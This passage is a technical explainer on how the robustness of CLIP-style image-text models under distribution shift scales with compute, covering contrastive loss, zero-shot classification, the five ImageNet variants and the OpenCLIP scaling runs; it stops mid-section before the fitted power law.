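# How the out-of-distribution robustness of image-text models scales with training compute, measured on ImageNet variants

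## Image-text models and zero-shot classification under distribution shift

An image-text model is a neural network trained on pictures and their captions, usually hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. The model maps each picture and each piece of text to a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs close together. In zero-shot classification, the trained model sorts pictures into categories by comparing each picture's vector with the vectors of the category names, without any training on the test's own labelled examples. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, and the standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

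Researchers have also built harder variants of the ImageNet test containing, for example, household objects in odd positions or drawings instead of photographs. Classifiers nearly always do worse on them. How much of that loss goes away with more training compute alone?

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained open versions of CLIP at several sizes. Four of these models were each trained on 34 billion samples (image-text pairs, counting repeats) from LAION-2B, an open set of 2.3 billion English pairs. The largest needs about 26 times as much computation per sample as the smallest. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.5% for the smallest model to 78.0% for the largest, while mean accuracy on five of the harder tests (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A) rose from 52.5% to 71.1%.

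Accuracy under distribution shift rose by 18.6 points and ordinary accuracy by 11.5. This is weak evidence that robustness grows faster, because accuracy under shift started at 52% rather than 66% and had more room to improve. The models are also four years old. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) have since derived scaling curves for newer open training sets, including DataComp and DFN, in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*.

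### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, first trained a network to write image captions. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contains, ignoring their order. They then replaced word prediction with the task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption, which made learning another four times as efficient.

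In the matching task, the model receives a batch of N image-text pairs. An image encoder, in most of these models a vision transformer, turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. (In a name like ViT-B/32, the letter is the transformer's size and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides the image into.) Each vector is then divided by its magnitude, which leaves only its direction. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

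Comparing every picture with every caption in a batch of N pairs gives an N × N table of similarities. The N true pairs are on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step included more than a billion mismatches.

The loss, known as InfoNCE, rewards high values on the diagonal relative to everything else in the same row and the same column. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it out in full:

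$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\ln\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here x_i is the normalised vector of picture i and y_i is that of its caption. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for picture i, out of all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for caption i, out of all N pictures. If every similarity were equal, both fractions would be 1/N and the loss would be ln N, about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768.

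The factor t is the inverse of a quantity called temperature and controls how sharply the probabilities react to small differences in similarity. Training adjusts t along with the model's weights. In CLIP, t started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

The loss treats every caption in the batch except a picture's own as wrong for that picture. This cannot be strictly true in a batch of tens of thousands of web pairs, since another picture may well show the same breed of dog. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption noisy and imperfect, but image-text models train well despite it.

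*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), an earlier paper on speech, images and text, introduced the name InfoNCE and showed what a network learns if it minimises such a loss perfectly. The score of a candidate x in a context c becomes proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the candidate's probability in that context divided by its overall probability. A caption therefore scores high for a picture if it appears with such pictures much more often than it appears in general, and being common does not by itself raise its score. This suits ImageNet, whose test set has the same number of pictures in every class.

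A common interpretation of InfoNCE is that it measures mutual information, roughly how much a picture tells you about its caption. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that this amount is at least ln N − L, where N is the batch size and L is the loss, and Cherti and colleagues cite the bound as a reason to make batches as large as possible. Later evidence suggests that this is a weak reason. A larger N raises the bound's maximum value but does not change the mutual information in the data. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different quantity, a relative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and that it recovers the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) only up to an unknown constant. This constant does not affect classification, because it is the same for every text compared with a given picture. The practical gain from very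 large batches is also small. When Cherti and colleagues increased the batch size from roughly 32,000 pairs to as many as 88,000, ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and Zhai and colleagues found little benefit beyond 32,000.

### Classifying one picture

Suppose the picture shows a crane standing in a marsh, and the task is to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Zero-shot classification starts by putting each class name into a sentence, or prompt, such as "A photo of a crane." Captions on the web are rarely single words, so a sentence resembles the training data more closely than the name alone does. Radford and colleagues used 80 templates on ImageNet, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". The text encoder turns each of the 80 sentences for a class into a vector. The average of these vectors, rescaled to length 1, is the class vector. The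 vectors for all 1,000 classes are computed once and stored.

The image encoder then turns the picture x into a vector φ(x), and the model predicts the class j whose vector c_j has the highest cosine similarity with it, φ(x)·c_j. Multiplying the similarities by t and applying the same exponential formula as in training converts them to probabilities without changing the ranking. With t at its cap of 100, similarities of 0.30 for one class and 0.26 for another give odds of about 55 to 1. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the top-ranked class is correct.

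Zero-shot classification can fail when two classes share a name. ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the machine used on building sites. If both are called "crane", they get identical class vectors, and no image encoder can separate them unless someone rewords the names.

Prompt wording has a measurable effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points from the plain photo template and another 3.5 from averaging over 80 templates. Across 36 datasets, they judged that better prompts helped about as much as using four times the compute. A scaling study therefore has to hold its prompts fixed. Prompts often differ between studies, and when they do, the accuracies are not strictly comparable. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, uses "This is a sketch of a [CLS]." for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of [CLS]."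 for ImageNet-R, so the class vectors reflect the type of shift before the model processes any images.

"Zero-shot" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. In older computer vision work, the term meant recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets absent from training, even though the training data may contain many examples of the same categories. They built CLIP's training set, WIT-400M, by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 queries. The queries included the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, so CLIP was very probably trained on thousands of captioned images of cranes, to take one ImageNet class.

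The zero-shot classification score measures only how well a model names things. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 open CLIP models on other skills. More compute did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning, and it improved counting only slowly. The error on sentences with negation stayed near 87%.

### Distribution shift

Most machine learning relies on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) uses P(X, Y) for this joint probability distribution over inputs X, here images, and labels Y. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

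Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the images change but the set of labels stays the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a self-driving car whose vision system was trained only on sunny roads. Snow is a covariate shift, so the system should still label a car in the snow as a car. If the system has no class for deer, a deer is a semantic shift, and the system should decline to label it.

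Two research fields study these cases, and confusingly, both use the term "out-of-distribution". OOD generalisation means labelling images correctly despite the shift, and is measured by accuracy. OOD detection means flagging unfamiliar inputs. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors react so strongly to changes of style that they can easily reject familiar classes. Such a detector might reject an ink drawing of a goldfish, which should be labelled "goldfish" in a robustness test. The five ImageNet variants all test generalisation, because every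 image that counts towards the score belongs to a class on the list.

The variants are also natural shifts, as defined by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A natural shift consists of new, unmodified pictures. A synthetic shift consists of existing pictures whose pixels have been altered to test robustness, by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, by repainting them in another style, or by making adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to fool a classifier. The distinction doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so a sketch of a goldfish found on the web is natural, while a photograph of a goldfish with digital fog added is synthetic.

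For years, most research on robustness relied on synthetic shifts, which are easy to produce and exactly defined. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts mostly does not predict robustness to natural ones. Techniques that protected a model against altered pixels often didn't help it on new pictures. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even that did not always work. Image-text models are trained on such data, which is a good reason to study them on natural shifts in particular.

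### Why ImageNet is the reference

This literature measures distribution shift relative to ImageNet. Taori and colleagues chose it because researchers had worked on it for a decade and hundreds of trained models were available. Those models had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, and the ordinary test used further pictures from the same collection, so the test was literally "in-distribution" for them. Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101, a common network of that generation, makes five times as many mistakes on natural shifts as on the ImageNet test. People, by contrast, were about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test in an experiment that Taori and colleagues cite.

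CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labelled set, so calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for CLIP is a convention. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet's training pictures on top of CLIP's image vectors, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the natural shifts fell slightly. ImageNet was evidently somewhat out of distribution for zero-shot CLIP. Recent papers use the term both literally and by convention. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) trains CLIP further on ImageNet before testing it, so the term is accurate there. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also uses ImageNet as its in-distribution reference, but for a model whose original training did not include the labelled set.

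The choice of reference test set affects which models look more robust. Radford and colleagues used ImageNet as the reference when they reported that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

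Shi and colleagues defend the convention on the grounds that ordinary pictures from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are fairly close to one another compared with sketches. That seems reasonable for ImageNet-Sketch, but it is much less convincing for ImageNet-V2, which repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure. For a model trained on web captions, it is hard to see why ImageNet should count as in-distribution and ImageNet-V2 as out-of-distribution.

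## The five ImageNet variants and what each one tests

ImageNet-V2 is the only one of the five variants whose makers tried to avoid any shift from ImageNet. The other four differ from it on purpose. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with artwork, ObjectNet puts household objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-A keeps only photographs that one particular network misclassified. The sizes below come from Cherti and colleagues' scaling study.

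| Set | What the pictures are | Pictures | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by ImageNet's own procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,889 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects, photographed in people's homes | 18,574 | 113 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 |

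### ImageNet-V2

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same 50,000 ImageNet test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set to find out whether the models had merely adapted to those pictures. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 candidates for one class and select those that belonged to it, and told them to avoid drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

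The grids also contained some of ImageNet's original test pictures, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. For each class, Recht and colleagues drew ten new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies and removed mislabelled ones by hand. On the resulting 10,000 pictures, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet. The accuracy of a ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

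Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, since the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is about one point. Adaptation to the old test is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest models most, since they had the most opportunity to adapt, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. Each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.1 extra points on the new set.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and supported this with two more test sets from the same pool. One used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below ImageNet. The other used the ten most-selected pictures in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points above ImageNet. All three sets share a source, a list of classes and a check for wrong labels, but average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest than on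 the hardest. In robustness work, "ImageNet-V2" usually means the hardest set, the one with matched selection frequencies.

Even that set may not be well matched. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, so two pictures with the same frequency can differ in how recognisable they are. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the accuracy drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was built. If this is right, most of the original drop came from how the pictures were selected, and ImageNet-V2 involves very little shift.

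Among the ImageNet-trained models that Taori and colleagues tested, ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 on rescaled axes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists ImageNet-V2 as an in-distribution test. A robustness average over the five variants therefore gives a fifth of its weight to something very close to ImageNet accuracy.

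### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R (the R is for "renditions") consists of images other than photographs, such as cartoons, which ImageNet's labellers were told to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues found the images mainly on Flickr, using queries that joined a class name to a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students then checked the results to remove wrong labels and pictures that fitted more than one class.

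ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some classes, such as radiators, have few renditions, and others are too alike to label reliably in a drawing. For example, few annotators could tell a cartoon of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier, which are separate classes in ImageNet. The smaller list also means that most mistakes on ImageNet-R confuse clearly different objects.

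A ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes and 36.1% of the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs added only about one point on ImageNet-R. Training on heavily distorted copies of the ImageNet pictures, made using DeepAugment and AugMix together, added almost eleven points. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks rely too much on texture, since distorting the training pictures makes texture a less reliable cue and adding more photographs does not.

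ImageNet-Sketch tests a similar weakness using only sketches. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) wanted test pictures without colour or natural texture, so that a model would have to use overall shape. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 pictures per class. They then deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. They aimed for 50 pictures in each of the 1,000 classes, and where fewer remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

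AlexNet, a 2012 network used as a baseline, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. The same architecture scored 56.5% on ImageNet in Recht and colleagues' tests. Some of its errors on the sketches, such as mistaking an Afghan hound for a mop and a stethoscope for a hook, fit the texture explanation well.

ImageNet-Sketch has received less cleaning than the other sets. The flipped copies mean that it contains fewer independent pictures than its size suggests. More tellingly, Hendrycks and colleagues reused its drawings in ImageNet-R, but first they had to take out mirrored duplicates, some completely black pictures and the "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. Anyone who runs the original ImageNet-Sketch still tests on all of these. (Wang and colleagues also give the size of the set as 50,000, slightly below the 50,889 in the scaling study.)

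The reuse also means that two of the five variants share pictures, so an unweighted average counts some of the sketches twice. Taori and colleagues also found that models behaved similarly on the two sets, so a gain on one will probably come with a gain on the other. An improvement on both is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than an improvement on two unrelated tests.

### ObjectNet

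People choose which photographs to share on Flickr, and they seldom share one of a chair lying on its side. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore had 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers take new photographs of objects at home with their phones. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. An animated box on the phone's screen showed the worker how to position the object. Workers read a short description of each type of object but, with two exceptions, saw no picture of it, because an example might have led them to choose a typical specimen.

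The workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Workers who lacked the right object often photographed a picture of one on a screen. The researchers removed these photographs, which made up 23% of submissions, because they are very easy for models to recognise. They also removed photographs from centralised workplaces, where many workers had used the same backgrounds.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, all of them things a person can safely move around a home. It has no animals, which make up a large part of ImageNet. Only 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet. According to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), those classes contain 18,574 pictures, which are the ones robustness studies use.

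On the shared classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to ObjectNet's random positions and settings. A ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. On images with only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to ImageNet levels. This suggests that the conditions matter, but it probably overstates their effect, because Barbu and colleagues ranked them separately for each class after seeing the scores, so some conditions will rank higher by luck.

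Their other experiment is more convincing. They retrained the network's last layer on a few ObjectNet pictures per class to test whether adapting it to the look of indoor phone photographs would be enough. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to only 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class typically added about 37 points.

Clutter is a rival explanation for the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. Borji argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many ObjectNet scenes contain several objects, while the label names just one. A network that predicts "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table is therefore marked wrong, even though the picture contains a table. *Contemplating real-world object classification* repeats the objection and suggests that the drop could arise merely because ImageNet networks were trained on pictures of single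 objects. Image-text models face the same difficulty because they have to summarise everything in a picture in one vector.

Clutter does not seem to explain all of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, though. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly central and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as fairly plain. Taori and colleagues report that Borji's own reanalysis still found a substantial drop after allowing for problems with the labels. ObjectNet most likely measures both the ability to recognise an object from an unusual angle and the ability to work out which object the photographer had in mind.

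### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

Unlike the other sets, ImageNet-A was built using a model to help select the pictures. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used a method called adversarial filtering. They collected a large pool of pictures, ran a fixed model on all of them, and discarded the ones it classified correctly. That model therefore gets every remaining picture wrong. The pictures are unaltered, so "adversarial" refers only to how they were selected.

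ImageNet-A also uses 200 classes, chosen so that confusing one with another would be an egregious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. It leaves out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". The pictures came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people upload and label wildlife sightings.

Two versions of ResNet-50 filtered the pictures, each classifying ten different crops of every picture. A picture was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Each specific confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, was then limited to 15 pictures so that the set would contain many kinds of mistake. Graduate students who had memorised the class list made the final selection by hand.

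For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. They could have picked hundreds more with extra time, so the last cut was partly for convenience. Even so, the final 80 are not a typical sample of dragonfly photographs.

The manual check matters more here than in the other sets. Ordinary users of the websites supplied the labels, and some were bound to be wrong. If a picture labelled "dragonfly" shows a damselfly, a good classifier will not predict "dragonfly", so the filter will keep the picture. Adversarial filtering therefore concentrates labelling errors along with hard pictures, and only a human check can separate the two.

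A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.2% on the finished set. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The filter makes a near-zero score unsurprising for a ResNet-50, but networks that played no part in the selection also did badly. A DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 only 6.1%. These networks evidently share many weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that backgrounds often misled them. For example, networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

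Not every architecture did so badly. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet data, reached 28.2%.

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and found a sharp bend, which they call a knee, at about 76% ImageNet accuracy, the level of a ResNet-50. Models below that level score close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above it, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

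Taori and colleagues attribute most of this shape to the filtering. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 tend to fail on the same pictures it does, and the filter has removed nearly all the pictures they could have classified correctly. A somewhat better model starts to solve some of the ResNet-50's failures, and its score rises sharply because the test contains only those failures. Its score on an unfiltered sample of dragonflies would rise far less. The steep section therefore reflects the choice of filtering model much more than a sudden gain in robustness.

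The same thing has happened with text. When SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense reasoning, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the new language model BERT reached 86%. Taori and colleagues cite this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models available at the time.

The bend complicates a scaling study because a series of models that crosses it will appear to gain robustness very fast, and ImageNet-A counts as much as any other variant in a five-set average. It is also unclear whether image-text models have a bend, or where it would fall. Taori and colleagues found it among classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, as the ResNet-50 was. A model trained on web captions may make different mistakes. If so, images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them would be less difficult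 for it, and it could score well above chance on ImageNet-A while its ordinary ImageNet accuracy was still below 76%.

### Comparing accuracy on the same classes

Three of the variants have fewer classes than ImageNet, and this alone changes the scores. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on the full ImageNet test but 92.1% when that test is limited to the 200 classes used in ImageNet-R. The score rises because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from and because the shorter list omits many classes that are easy to confuse.

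The ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R, which is about 40 points below its accuracy on the full ImageNet test and 56 points below its accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The 56-point gap is the right one to use, because the 40-point gap also reflects an easier list of classes, which partly offsets the accuracy lost to the artwork.

To match the classes, the evaluator keeps only the ImageNet test pictures that belong to the variant's classes and lets the model choose only among those classes on both tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this for ImageNet-R. Restricting the choices is simple with a zero-shot model, since the evaluator computes class vectors for 200 names instead of 1,000.

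The adjustment could be smaller for ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues found that the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, which reduces the advantage of having fewer classes to choose from.

Headline comparisons often set average accuracy on the variants against ImageNet accuracy without matching the classes. For the largest model in Cherti and colleagues' main series, the average over the five variants is only 7 points below ImageNet accuracy. But the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes, while three of the five variants use 200 or 113. On matched classes the gap would almost certainly be wider. Without matching, the trend across models is more reliable than the size of the gap. Taori and colleagues repeated their plots with unmatched ImageNet accuracy and reached the same conclusions.

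### Names, image processing and labels

Zero-shot scores depend on the name the evaluator gives each class, and the variants add naming problems of their own. ObjectNet has its own class names, which someone had to match to ImageNet's, and the same word can mean different things in the two lists. The ResNet-152 in Barbu and colleagues' tests scored 60% to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills but less than 5% on plates. In WordNet, the class "plate" is a main course served on a plate. An empty dinner plate is arguably a different class, so the low score may partly reflect mismatched labels.

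Prompts that name a style, such as "a sketch of a crane", also help more on some variants than others, because the images in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have no common style to name.

Image processing can also affect results. Each ObjectNet picture has a red border one pixel wide, which lets people search the web for copies that have leaked into training sets. Evaluators must remove the border before testing, and Taori and colleagues cut two pixels from every side. They also re-saved the ImageNet-V2 pictures with JPEG compression settings similar to those of the original test set, because compression can noticeably affect accuracy.

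Cropping and resolution can matter for similar reasons. Evaluation code commonly shrinks a picture and cuts out a central square, which is harmless when the object is large and in the middle. Most ImageNet pictures and many ObjectNet pictures are like this, but an insect near the edge of a wildlife photograph can be partly cut off or shrink to a few pixels. A model that takes larger input images has an advantage in such cases, even if it handles unfamiliar scenes no better.

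Label errors affect ImageNet too. Many of its test pictures show more than one of the 1,000 classes, but the standard score accepts only one answer. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* uses both the original labels and a corrected set called ImageNet-ReaL, which allows several labels per picture and fixes many of the original ones. The original labels can distort an accuracy gap in either direction, because a model can lose credit for naming an object that is in the picture but isn't the labeled one, or gain credit by learning the annotators' habits. Learning those habits should mainly help classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, which would slightly inflate their ImageNet accuracy relative to that of zero-shot models.

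Human accuracy gives a rough idea of how high a score on each variant could go. People do about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A. Barbu and colleagues report about 95% for seven annotators on ObjectNet, but call the result preliminary. The annotators also had an easier task than the models, because they said which objects were present in a scene, whereas a model has to pick the one object that the label names. As indirect evidence for renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

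These figures suggest that very large drops, like the ResNet-50's 56 points on ImageNet-R, are caused by the models rather than the pictures. They are much less useful for interpreting small differences at high accuracy. If careful people get 90% on ImageNet-A, some of the remaining 10% may be pictures that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and no amount of training compute will make a model match a wrong label except by luck. A curve that predicts error falling steadily towards zero must therefore become inaccurate before it gets there, and sooner on the variants with the worst labels.

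## How training compute is counted and the curve is fitted

A scaling curve needs a single number for the computation that went into each model. Cherti and colleagues multiply the work a model does on one image-text pair by the number of pairs it processes in training:

$$C = \text{GMAC per sample} \times \text{samples seen}$$

A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) is one multiplication followed by one addition, and a GMAC is a billion MACs. ViT-H/14, the largest model in the main series, uses 190.97 GMAC per image-text pair across its image and text encoders, so training it on 34 billion pairs takes about 6.5 × 10¹² GMAC.

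Nezhurina and colleagues count floating-point operations instead, in billions (GFLOPs). A multiply-accumulate contains two operations, so their figures are almost twice as large, for example 370.28 GFLOPs per pair for ViT-H/14. Both studies count only the forward pass, in which the model computes its vectors. They leave out the backward pass, which determines how to adjust the weights and takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Since this ratio is about the same for every model, the omission shifts a scaling curve sideways but doesn't change its slope.

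GPU-hours would be a worse measure of training compute than the number of operations. Cherti and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU-hours to train a ViT-B/32 on 34 billion samples from LAION-400M, and about 42,000 to train the same model on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, even though both runs took the same number of operations. The LAION-2B run used 824 GPUs instead of 128, and each GPU was presumably much less busy.

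Counting operations can also understate training compute, because the count covers only the final stage of training. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) started its image encoders from networks already trained on images. Its ViT-L/14 reached 79.8% on ImageNet after 4 billion samples, while Cherti and colleagues' ViT-L/14, trained from scratch, reached 75.2% after 34 billion. Multiplying operations per sample by the number of samples would make the EVA-CLIP model appear to have needed very little compute for its accuracy, because the formula leaves out the encoder's earlier training. Scaling curves fitted to this count are therefore meaningful only if all the models start from scratch.

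### Model size, samples seen and unique data

The same amount of compute can buy a large model with short training or a small model with long training. Three of Cherti and colleagues' LAION-2B models happen to have used nearly equal amounts:

| Model | GMAC per sample | Samples seen | Compute (GMAC) | ImageNet accuracy | Average over the five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7.40 | 34 billion | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 66.5% | 52.5% |
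| ViT-B/16 | 20.57 | 13 billion | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 68.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.73 | 3 billion | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 68.9% | 57.6% |

The large model is more accurate by 2.4 points on ImageNet and 5.1 points on the variants. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine accuracy, and anyone fitting a scaling curve has to assume that the compute was divided sensibly.

The formula does not include the number of unique pairs in the training set. A model trained on 34 billion samples uses the same compute whether it sees each pair in LAION-2B about 15 times or each of the 80 million pairs in LAION-80M about 425 times. Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 both ways, and its average accuracy on the variants was 67.6% with LAION-2B and 54.2% with LAION-80M. With LAION-400M it was 65.3%.

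More unique data helps only if training is long enough to use it. After training on 13 billion samples, ViT-B/32 scored 63.2% on ImageNet with LAION-400M and 62.5% with LAION-2B. After 34 billion, it scored 2.4 points higher with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M.

### The OpenCLIP runs

Cherti and colleagues trained 29 models with the open-source code OpenCLIP, and the models share its name. They trained ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 nine times each, once for every combination of training set (LAION-80M, LAION-400M or LAION-2B) and duration (3, 13 or 34 billion samples seen). The larger models needed too much compute for a full grid, so they trained ViT-H/14 once, on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, and ViT-g/14 once, on 13 billion. Altogether the runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours.

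Each training duration needed its own run because the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, fell gradually and reached its minimum at the end of the run. A model taken from the middle of a longer run would still have a high learning rate and would probably score worse than one whose run was scheduled to end at that point. Using such models would make short training look less effective than it is.

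Cherti and colleagues also checked how much accuracy varies for reasons unrelated to scale. Two ViT-B/32 models trained with identical settings scored 63.28% and 63.67% on ImageNet. They describe the variance as around 0.1%, but the 0.39-point gap is more useful for comparing two models. Changing the batch size had a similar effect. LAION-400M came from a separate run of the procedure used to collect LAION-2B, so they also had to check that it could stand in for a smaller LAION-2B. A ViT-B/32 trained on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B scored 63.56%, against 63.37% for one trained on LAION-400M.

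These effects are small compared with the difference between a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-H/14. But all the checks used ImageNet accuracy, mostly with the smallest model, so they are a poor guide to the noise in ImageNet-A, where a modest change in the model can change the score a lot. Cherti and colleagues also say that they could not fully tune the settings of the largest models, which matter most for extrapolation.

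### Fitting a straight line to the logarithms

To fit a curve to the runs, Cherti and colleagues divide the compute axis into bins and keep only the model with the lowest error in each bin. These models approximate the compute frontier, the lowest error achievable at each level of compute. If the three models in the table above fell into one bin, the fit would use only the ViT-L/14.

They then fit a power law, with error E as a fraction between 0 and 1:

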